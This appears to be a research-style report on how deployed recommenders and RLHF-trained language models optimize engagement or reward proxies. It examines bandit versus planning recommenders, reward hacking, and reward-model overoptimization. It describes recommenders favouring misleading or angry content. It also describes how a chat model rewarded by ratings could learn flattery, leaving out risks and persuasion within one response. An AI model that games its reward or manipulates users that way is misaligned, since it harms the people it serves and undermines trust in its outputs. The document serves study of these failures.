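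*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a shopping site that used LinUCB to arrange the rows of products on its product pages. In a test on 30% of the site's traffic that lasted almost two weeks, LinUCB got a higher click-through rate than a fixed order. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes another LinUCB system, which chose among five push messages and picked one at random 10% of the time. Only the random picks provide data for evaluating other policies.

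Dream11, a fantasy sports platform, used a bandit to choose which contests each user saw and extended it to all users from May 2025. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports that the bandit's reward weighted revenue at 1, and short-term engagement and long-term retention at 0.5 each. Because the reward includes retention, this bandit is less short-sighted than a horizon of 1 suggests.

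Li's 2023 lecture also lists Netflix and Spotify as users of bandits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, says that Netflix developed a reward for long-term satisfaction in a setting with bandit feedback.

A company's research paper doesn't prove that the company uses the method. In *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023), Meta researchers presented a neural form of Thompson sampling and hoped it would inspire adoption in real systems. Microsoft did sell contextual bandits, as a cloud service called Personalizer. According to its *Personalizer documentation*, customers could not create new Personalizer resources after September 20, 2023, and Microsoft set the service's retirement for October 1, 2026.

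### How YouTube lengthened the horizon

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that YouTube was using as one of its many candidate generators. A neural network gives each of millions of videos a probability. When a viewer watches a video, training raises that video's probability in proportion to the discounted reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. A bandit would use only the reward from the video itself. If the reward were minutes watched, a three-minute clip followed by forty minutes of other videos would get a credit of 3 from a bandit and up to 43 from this system.

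The training data came from older recommenders, so each example needs an inverse-propensity weight. The exact weight is the product of the ratios of the new policy's probability to the old one's, for the current video and every later one. If the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the weight would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and that example would count as much as about a thousand examples with a weight of 1. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current video and capped it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

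Dropping the later ratios also limits how well the system can plan. The discounted reward then reflects what happened when older recommenders chose the later videos, not what would happen under the new policy. A video that changes a viewer's taste gets credit for doing so only if the older recommenders then showed videos that suited the new taste. Repeated retraining can weaken this limit, as in the earlier three-article example.

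YouTube also had to explore. Chen and colleagues rejected ε-greedy because picking at random from millions of videos would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Instead, they sampled from the videos that the network rated most probable. Showing these sampled recommendations to 5% of users and training on the results raised viewing time by 0.07%.

Their largest gain in viewing time, 0.85%, came from adjusting the training to account for YouTube showing many videos at once. Both groups in that test had the same long-term reward, so the gain did not come from planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so adding the gains together would be a mistake.

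Ie and colleagues did test planning against a short-sighted objective. Their system, SlateQ, replaced the YouTube ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over a period of days. The network design, the input features and the other predictions stayed the same. SlateQ learned from pairs of consecutive visits to the homepage, and its training target for a video that the viewer clicked was

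engagement now + discount × Σ P(click on j) × Q(j),

where the sum runs over the videos on the viewer's next homepage and Q(j) is the current estimate of video j's long-term value. Suppose she watches for 5 minutes, and her next page has two videos with click probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and long-term values of 10 and 20 minutes. Before discounting, the target is 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 minutes. The discount grows with the time between the visits.

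A homepage shows a set of videos, called a slate, and the number of possible slates grows quickly with the number of candidates. Choosing three videos from 20 candidates gives 1,140 possible slates. SlateQ avoids learning a separate value for each slate by assuming that only the videos a viewer consumes affect her later behavior. It then computes a slate's value from the values of its individual videos. The same assumption means that an alarming thumbnail she sees but doesn't click is treated as having no lasting effect.

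Ie and colleagues ran SlateQ for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's traffic. Users who got SlateQ's recommendations had significantly more engagement time per session than users of the production ranker. The researchers plotted the gain over time but gave no overall figure.

### Deciding whether to send a notification

Predicted clicks are a poor guide to which notifications are worth sending, because some people would have opened the app anyway. Facebook replaced its weighted score for certain notifications with a form of Q-learning that compares the long-run value of sending a notification with that of dropping it. The system sends the notification if

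1 / (1 + e^(−[Q(send) − Q(drop)])) ≥ threshold.

Suppose the values are 5.0 and 4.9 for Ana, who uses Facebook constantly, and 2.0 and 1.2 for Ben, who rarely does. The formula gives about 0.52 for Ana and 0.69 for Ben. With a threshold of 0.6, only Ben gets the notification, even if Ana is more likely to click on it.

The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent. Gauci and colleagues retrained the model daily on data from the people it served. It did about as well as the old system at first, then did better as it learned from its own decisions. They reported a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but gave no figure. Since the new system also changed what counted as success, the longer horizon may explain only part of the gain.

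Facebook's engineers built a tool to check whether a problem calls for planning. It trains a model to predict the next state and the reward, then looks for a state feature that both depends on the action and helps predict the reward. If there is no such feature, planning has no benefit. This is a practical test of the bandit assumption, but it can detect only changes recorded in the logged features. If showing partisan articles changed a reader's politics and no feature reflected that, the tool would miss it.

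### Planning a few videos ahead

RecoMind, which Ben Ayed and colleagues developed at Pinterest, turns an existing one-step recommender into a planner. The one-step model predicts whether a user will watch, save or hide a video, or leave. RecoMind uses these predictions to simulate user sessions and trains a Q-learner on those sessions. The reward is the predicted chance that the user saves the video. The discount factor γ is 0.75, so a save five videos later counts 24% as much as a save now, and a save ten videos later counts 6% as much.

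The simulated session ends when the user leaves, so the planner scores videos lower if they drive people away. Suppose users save video type A with probability 0.10 but leave after it 20% of the time, while they save type B with probability 0.09 and leave 5% of the time. A one-step recommender shows A. With γ = 0.75, always showing A yields 0.10 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.25 discounted saves, and always showing B yields 0.09 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31, so the planner shows B.

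The simulator keeps each user's profile fixed for the whole session and updates only the list of recent videos and responses. RecoMind could therefore learn to exploit a mood that lasts a few videos, but not a change in taste that takes months.

### Reinforcement learning with a one-step reward

The label "reinforcement learning" doesn't reliably indicate how far ahead a recommender plans. One example is Kuaishou's OneRec, which handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps in June 2025. OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. During training, it produces many candidate videos for a user, and a separate model gives each one a preference score based on predicted responses such as clicks, likes and long views. Training then makes videos that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

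No term in this objective measures what the user does after later recommendations. The user's history is the context, the video is the action and the preference score is the reward, so this is a contextual bandit objective. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, likewise observed that OneRec learns to agree with its reward model and does not optimize long-term reward.

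Another Kuaishou system does plan far ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the long-run value of the relationship between a user and a video creator. The company first used it on live streams to raise revenue, with the number of users who sent gifts as one metric, and then tried it on short videos.

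Netflix's GenRec, a ranker built on a large language model, falls between a bandit and a recommender that plans ahead. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, state its goal as long-term member satisfaction, but they train it by supervised learning. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each past choice is associated with outcomes such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalog, and these estimates are used to weight the training examples.

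The weights change the probabilities the model learns. Suppose members in the same context play a series half the time and a film half the time. Without weights, the model learns a probability of 50% for each. If the series has a weight of 0.5 and the film 1.5, it learns 25% and 75%, so GenRec ranks the film first. GenRec doesn't simulate future visits and takes the future into account only through the reward models.

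Pinterest has used later behavior as a training signal too. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that predicts whether users will return to an item they save on the same day or within a week of saving it. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

### What the live tests measured

| System | Compared with | Reported gain | Does the test isolate planning? |
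|---|---|---|---|
| SlateQ, YouTube | Production ranker for immediate engagement | More engagement time per session | Largely |
| RecoMind, 40 million users | One-step ranking by predicted saves | Saves +3.69%, videos watched +8.85%, watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% | Largely |
| Facebook notifications | Weighted predictions | More activity and interactions | No, the reward changed too |
| Kuaishou's user–creator system, short videos, late 2024 | Users without the new system | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% | Not clearly |
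| OneRec, Kuaishou's two apps | Older multi-stage recommender | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% | No, OneRec's reward is one-step |
| GenRec, Netflix | Older production ranker | Core metric +0.006% | No, the whole model changed |

RecoMind's gains are far larger than the others, probably in part because it was compared with a weak baseline that ranked videos by predicted saves alone. A production ranker such as YouTube's combines several predictions, so replacing one would probably gain less. RecoMind's reward was saves, but saves rose much less than watching did. Planning for saves lengthened sessions, and a longer session has more videos in it even if the user likes each one no better.

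Small percentage gains can still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, though the papers sometimes overstate their effect. The Kuaishou paper equates a retention gain of about 0.021% with millions of additional active users, but even with a billion users, that gain would be only about 210,000 people.

### The commercial case for planning

Companies have good reasons to look past the next click. Ben Ayed and colleagues argue that one-step recommenders tend to show repetitive, narrow content. In a rotting bandit, boredom alone doesn't require planning. But if a bored user leaves, the company loses every later click, and a one-step objective doesn't count that loss.

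Clickbait is a similar problem. In one of the simulations by Ie and colleagues, items differed in quality as well as in immediate appeal. The best planner got 2.4% more total engagement than the myopic recommender, and its users got items of higher average quality (−0.39 versus −0.51). The simulation's designers chose how much quality increases engagement, so this result shows that planning can favor better content, but not that it will on a real site. Li and colleagues at Netflix worried that a model trained only on past viewing would favor immediate clicks over exploration and retention.

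But a planner is harder to train and test. Long-term outcomes are noisy and arrive late, so Netflix relies on proxies. Evaluating a planner on old logs requires either multiplying many probability ratios, which makes the estimate unstable, or trusting a model of how users respond. Matveev and colleagues combined both methods on a public music dataset. Their planner, with γ = 0.9, had a higher estimated reward per session than models that predict the next song, but they did not test it on live users.

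Cost is another obstacle. In preliminary experiments at Netflix, reinforcement learning brought further gains over supervised training, but Li and colleagues put it off because training was too expensive. Costs may be falling. RecoMind took two days to train on eight graphics processors, and Ben Ayed and colleagues estimate that its approach cuts development time from months to weeks.

Rewarding a recommender for what users do later makes planning worthwhile, but it also creates a risk to users. A system rewarded for longer sessions gets credit for sparing users a dull video, and equally for keeping them watching after they meant to stop. A system rewarded for gifts to streamers over many weeks gets credit for a habit of spending, whether or not the viewer can afford it. The objectives create these incentives, but the engagement figures in the table don't show how far the systems acted on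 them.

### What outsiders can't see

Published papers give an incomplete and dated picture of the recommenders in use today. Ie and colleagues describe an experiment on YouTube, not a permanent change, and Chen and colleagues cover one of many candidate generators. Companies rarely publish the exact rewards and weights, and have little reason to write about a system that failed or upset its users.

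An outsider also can't tell a bandit from a planner just by watching the recommendations. In the earlier example, a bandit shows the partisan article if it gets 0.35 clicks at first, and a planner shows it even at 0.20, so readers could keep getting partisan articles from either system. To tell which one chose them, the outsider would need the training objective and the predicted values for the articles that the site didn't show.

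The SlateQ and RecoMind tests come closest to a field comparison of myopic and planning recommenders, but their published results concern engagement. Ben Ayed and colleagues also found no change in their measures of diversity and fairness, but these describe the recommendations, not the users' preferences or well-being. Both companies had already randomly assigned users to the two kinds of recommender, which is the hardest part of such a study for an outsider to arrange. To learn how planning affects people, they could have surveyed both groups before and after the test and run it long enough for tastes to change.

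## What reward hacking is still possible in a bandit recommender, and what limits it?

Companies reward their recommenders for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, because it is much easier to measure than whether a reader found an article worth reading. Engagement is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers value. Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend.

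A recommender can hack its reward by picking items that score well now but are worth little to the reader, such as articles with misleading headlines. It can also change the reader so that later items score better, as when a partisan article makes her click on more partisan articles. A bandit's one-step objective removes the incentive to change her for the sake of later clicks, but it still rewards items that get clicks today and are worth little to her.

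### Three articles and three rewards

Suppose a site can show a reader one of three articles, and she would rate each from 0 to 10 after reading it. The last two columns multiply the per-click figures by the chance of a click.

| Article | Chance of a click | Minutes read after a click | Rating after a click | Minutes per showing | Value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading headline | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
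| Angry argument | 0.20 | 6 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Useful guide | 0.12 | 4 | 8 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

A bandit rewarded for clicks learns to show the misleading headline, which gives the reader 0.30 points of value per visit, less than the 0.55 she would get from articles picked at random. A better bandit algorithm would only learn to show it sooner. The bandit makes her worse off without planning ahead or changing her tastes.

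Rewarding the bandit for minutes instead of clicks stops it from showing the misleading headline, because readers abandon it quickly. The bandit then shows the angry argument, which is worth 0.40 per visit and is still worse than a random choice.

YouTube made this kind of change in 2012, when it began to favor watch time over clicks. It later reached its goal of a billion hours of watch time a day, as Gilbert and colleagues note. Ranking by watch time penalizes videos that viewers abandon at once, but it favors any video that holds them, whether or not they are glad afterwards that they watched. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who decides deliberately whether to start watching, but whose impulses determine how long she continues. Some items hold everyone longer, including users who would get more out of other items, and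 viewing time alone can't identify those users.

Many platforms now also ask people directly, using questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of 18 experts that covered seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention.

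In the example, a recommender rewarded based on ratings would pick the useful guide. But few people answer surveys. If one visit in 1,000 produces an answer, a site with a million visits and 10,000 articles has one answer for every ten articles, but it has click data for every visit. Milli and colleagues say that engagement therefore still dominates ranking decisions.

### What engagement selected on Twitter

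Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 to find out how far engagement departs from what people say they want. They recruited 806 users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

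Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, and ranked tweets by a weighted combination of these predictions. It was not strictly a bandit, but it depended on the same kind of proxy. The table shows how its choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
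|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The audit suggests that engagement was a weak proxy overall for what people wanted to see, and a misleading one for politics, where people wanted the tweets selected by the ranking less than those a chronological feed would have shown.

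The audit captured a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

A later study of the same site, by then called X, suggests that one part of the proxy may be at fault. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. The correlation with the values that X's algorithm amplified was −0.15.

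Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Replies were almost uncorrelated with that match (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), which fits other research showing that people often reply to object. Yet the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a 1% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like.

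Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and so receive more of them. A bandit could create the same loop from behavioral feedback, without planning. The researchers have not tested the loop causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 participants.

### Creators adapt to the learner

The people who make the content also respond to the reward. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail, which may at first predict clicks well. Once a recommender relies on it, makers of poor videos add celebrities to their thumbnails, and the face stops predicting anything useful. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

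Creators can also plan ahead, even if the recommender can't. In the earlier example, a bandit doesn't show new readers a partisan article with a click rate of 0.20 when a balanced one gets 0.30. A publisher who wants loyal partisan readers next year can give the article a more sensational headline and raise its first-visit click rate to 0.35. The bandit then shows the article because it is more likely to get an immediate click, and the new readers become loyal partisan readers, as the publisher planned.

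*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, uses a formal model to show another way creators can take advantage of a learning algorithm. In the model, creators publish something new in every round. The platform has to choose a creator before it has any feedback on the new item, so it relies on how users liked each creator's earlier work. A creator loses an amount that rises with her effort p (p² in the version that is simplest to work through) and gains 1 when the platform chooses her.

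The platform runs a standard learning algorithm with a learning rate η, which sets how strongly each new result changes its choices. One round of effort p can raise the creator's chance of selection in any later round by at most ηp. If she discounts each further round by β, all those future gains are worth at most ηp × β/(1 − β). When the cost p² is higher than that, she does better by making no effort in that round. Her effort therefore can't exceed

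p ≤ η × β/(1 − β).

These algorithms usually lower η over time, for instance as 1/√t, to keep regret low. With β = 0.9, the limit on effort is then 0.9 in round 100, 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000. These figures assume that the platform observes every creator's work. Hu and colleagues proved a looser limit for bandit feedback, which also falls toward zero.

The decline in this model comes from slow learning, which gives creators little reason to make an effort today. It happens even though the reward is the true value to the user, so a perfect reward would not prevent it.

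Hu and colleagues propose that the platform stop recommending any creator whose work ever falls below a set quality. With ten creators and the same β, a threshold just under √(0.9/10) = 0.3 keeps every creator's effort at that level until the last round. The proof requires the platform to observe the quality of everything creators make, and they leave the case with bandit feedback as an open question. Applying the threshold to clicks instead of quality could easily backfire. In the three-article example, a minimum click rate of 0.15 would remove the useful guide and keep the misleading headline.

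### What the missing ability to plan limits

Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking "remains a risk" in bandits, but say it is "mediated" by the bandits' inability to plan manipulation over longer horizons. By "mediated" they seem to mean "reduced."

A bandit's inability to plan protects against reward hacking that works by changing readers, though a bandit can still change them by accident. It doesn't protect against articles that score well today but are worth little, and with clickbait it can make the problem worse.

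Gilbert and colleagues observe that on social media, a very short horizon makes it harder for a system to distinguish content that engages people from content they value. They don't recommend a long horizon as a fix, because a system that anticipates when users will leave might learn to keep them using it compulsively.

The evidence from Twitter is about reward hacking that a recommender can do without planning ahead. There is little field evidence about how often deployed recommenders plan to change their users. A bandit's inability to plan therefore does little to prevent the problems researchers have already measured, and matters more as a safeguard against what a more powerful learner might discover.

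### Restricting what the site can show

A bandit can only choose from the actions it has. It can't write a more misleading headline, so the worst article in the catalog limits the harm it can do. In Yahoo's front-page experiment, human editors chose the pool of articles. If a pool contained only useful guides, clicks would be a fairly safe reward.

This protection weakens when creators can add to the catalog. In *CS 234 Winter 2022 HW 5*, a Stanford course assignment, students simulate a video site that uses LinUCB, with 25 users and ten initial videos. In one version, creators regularly add a video that blends the two the algorithm has recently shown most. The algorithm's past choices then affect which videos it can show later, an effect that the basic bandit model leaves out.

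According to Gilbert and colleagues, engineers also use rules of thumb for novelty and diversity because their models don't represent boredom. Such rules do little to correct poor proxies. In the example, if no article may take more than half of the showings, a bandit rewarded for clicks splits them between the misleading headline and the angry argument, and the value to the reader rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. Banning misleading headlines raises it to 0.40, because the bandit shows the angry argument instead.

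A more effective rule has to identify the content that makes the proxy misleading. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested such a rule on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or support for undemocratic behavior. For one week, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. 1,256 people completed the study.

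On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Small effects remain possible, since most of the differences in engagement were in the expected direction.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings for much longer, with 9,386 people. For six months around the same election, a browser extension applied one of five rankings to their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, or left the feeds unchanged. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Others added news or political posts chosen to cross party lines. On average across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party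 and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100.

The effect on engagement differed between platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking apparently wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there. A company can't assume that every restriction will reduce engagement.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the new rankings (0.038 standard deviations). The decline was concentrated among people whose feeds gained news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A rule that helps with one social problem can therefore make a feed less pleasant. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so all the effects were probably smaller than they would have been if the platforms had changed the rankings themselves.

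### Choosing a better reward

A site could instead reward what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated, keeping the ten the person most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. A survey reward can favor content that flatters people's existing views. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, this problem largely went away. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected roughly half of those, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

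Users can also try to correct the proxy by changing their own behavior. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 30 minutes and useful ones for 10. In Shirali's model, the user has to refuse tempting videos more than two thirds of the time before useful ones earn the site more viewing time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so refusing is worthwhile only if the user thinks far enough ahead. Shirali proved that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead the user needs to think. This result is mathematical, and people may not use such a button as the model assumes.

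Engineers can test each component of a reward by removing it and comparing the resulting policy with the original, a method called ablation that Gilbert and colleagues discuss. For example, X could remove replies from its score and check whether people see fewer posts they object to. An ablation can reveal that a component has too much influence, but it can't add a value that no component measures.

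### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users for whom a site turns its recommender off or keeps an older version running. Outside events affect both this group and other users, so a difference between them is evidence of what the recommender did. Surveying both groups can also reveal effects that clicks don't measure.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

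The result from X shows that a feed can change what people think. It doesn't show that the algorithm chose posts because they would have that effect, as a system planning to manipulate users would.

Holdouts need many people when effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 17,000 people in each group. Measuring the same people before and after reduces that number. Large platforms can easily recruit groups of this size, but outside researchers would struggle to. If a company keeps whichever version gets the most clicks over several months, the comparison becomes another outer loop that selects for clicks.

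The larger weakness is that both groups see content from the same creators. If writers produce angrier headlines because the algorithm rewards them, those headlines reach the holdout group too, and the comparison misses the change. Stray and colleagues say their own design can't measure such effects. Milli and colleagues add that earlier recommendations influence which accounts people follow, so even a chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm.

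One way to avoid this is to separate the groups more completely. The AEA RCT Registry lists a "parallel-world" experiment on a news feed, scheduled to run from June 2026 to March 2027. In such experiments, each group's behavior affects only the rankings that group sees, so researchers can watch the feedback develop separately in each one. Creators who publish to all the groups would still connect them.

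### Monitoring for drift

A proxy that works at launch may stop working later, as happened with the celebrity thumbnails. A site can check for this by regularly asking a random sample of readers to rate the articles they clicked on. If the average rating falls from 7 to 5 while clicks hold steady, clicks have become a worse guide to value.

A stable or rising average is less informative. Suppose 60 readers rate the site's articles at 8 and 40 rate them at 3, for an average of 6.0. If 30 of the dissatisfied readers leave, the average rises to about 7.3, although nobody is happier than before. The average can also rise because readers have come to like whatever the site shows them. To detect these problems, the site has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, and compare them with a holdout group.

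Monitoring for drift also misses a proxy that was poor from the start. The misleading headline would get the same high click rate and the same low rating every month, so no alarm based on change would go off. To catch this problem, someone has to decide in advance what rating is too low.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers record these decisions in a Reward Report, a public document they start before deployment and keep updating afterwards. The report explains what a system is optimizing and why, which other rewards the designers considered, and what would lead them to change course, whereas existing documents called model cards describe trained models and their recommended uses. The table lists the six parts of a Reward Report, with possible entries for the news site.

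| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the recommender, and since when |
| Optimization intent | Clicks stand in for articles that readers find worthwhile; misleading headlines are a known failure |
| Institutional interface | How readers and publishers can complain or appeal |
| Implementation | Reward of 1 for a click; one showing in ten chosen at random |
| Evaluation | Results from old logs and from a holdout group |
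| System maintenance | Review every three months, or sooner if the average rating falls below 6 |

For a bandit, the report would also give the designers' reasons for leaving out control feedback and their monitoring plan. Gilbert and colleagues want monitoring to be more thorough when the stakes are higher, and suggest that it cover users' comments and complaints as well as numerical measures.

A site could report that rewarding clicks favors misleading headlines and still go on rewarding clicks, so the proposal depends on regulators, courts or the public acting on what they read. Gilbert and colleagues connect reward hacking with liability law. Under a negligence standard, designers are at fault only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, and a report that lists misleading headlines as a known failure would be evidence that they had foreseen it. Companies therefore have a reason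 to list fewer known failures, unless the law also penalizes omissions.

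## Does the argument carry over to language models trained on single responses?

Much of the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant is a contextual bandit problem. The model first learns to continue text from a large collection of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model responds to prompts and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and the rating is the reward. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

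OpenAI used the same term to describe how it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the setup as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt". The model writes one response, receives a score, and the episode ends.

The score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. For InstructGPT, hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give the preferred ones higher scores. The score is a rough proxy for human preference. When OpenAI tested reward models on labelers whose rankings were not in the training data, the models picked the preferred response in a pair 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

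A model trained this way isn't rewarded for changing users so that they give better ratings later. Gilbert and colleagues' conclusion about planning therefore applies to it as much as to a news recommender. But the conclusion rules out less manipulation for a language model, because a single response can affect a reader far more than a choice of article can.

### Why choosing token by token doesn't change this

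A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token affects the ones that follow. That looks like a Markov decision process, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes it as one. The state is the prompt x plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Every token earns 0 except the one that ends the response y, which earns the score R(x, y). With no discounting, the total is

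0 + 0 + … + 0 + R(x, y) = R(x, y).

This is the same as the reward in the bandit version, so the same policy is best in both. *Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that the problem reduces to a bandit, because the text changes only when the model adds to it, and the model is scored only at the end. Programmers use both views. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some methods estimate a separate value at each token, while others compute one number for the whole response and apply it to every token. The choice affects how well training works, but either way the score is for the whole response.

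However, the bandit's action has to be the whole response rather than a single token. If a response opens with "I'm afraid not", the model gets no reward for those words when it writes them, and their value depends on the answer they lead to. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) does analyze each token as a separate bandit, but it relies on a special reward to do so and warns that the method wouldn't work for every reward.

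The model therefore learns to plan within a response. It may reason for thousands of tokens before answering a math problem, but the task is still a bandit problem if nobody replies until it has finished. The task is also a bandit problem, with a horizon of 1, if the prompt contains nine earlier exchanges and training scores only the tenth response.

### What one response can do

Unlike a news site's bandit, a language model isn't limited to a catalog. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, including flattery, lies and skilled persuasion. Training samples only some of these, but it repeatedly makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so the model can move step by step toward text no developer thought of.

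A recommender would need many articles over many visits to persuade a reader of an opinion. A chat assistant can praise the user, leave out a risk, appeal to a fear she has just mentioned and ask for her agreement, all in one response. A one-step objective rewards these tactics if they raise the rating, just as it rewards an alarming headline. The context also makes manipulation easier, because users tell a chat assistant much more about themselves than a reader's clicks reveal.

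A horizon of 1 gives less protection as responses get longer, because more of what would once have been a multi-step plan fits into a single action.

### Optimizing the reward model too hard

The simplest kind of reward hacking here is to find responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the InstructGPT setting, where each episode is one response. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels, optimized responses against a proxy, and then scored those responses with the gold model.

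They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150, and is back down to 0.81 at n = 10,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d.

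Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving away from the original by subtracting from its reward, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

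Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

More comparison data raises the best achievable gold score, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. They also used the gold scores to find each peak. A real developer has no gold model and may stop too early or too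 late.

Both experiments show that over-optimization doesn't require planning. However, they compare one model's scores with another's, so they don't show how quickly real people's approval would fall.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

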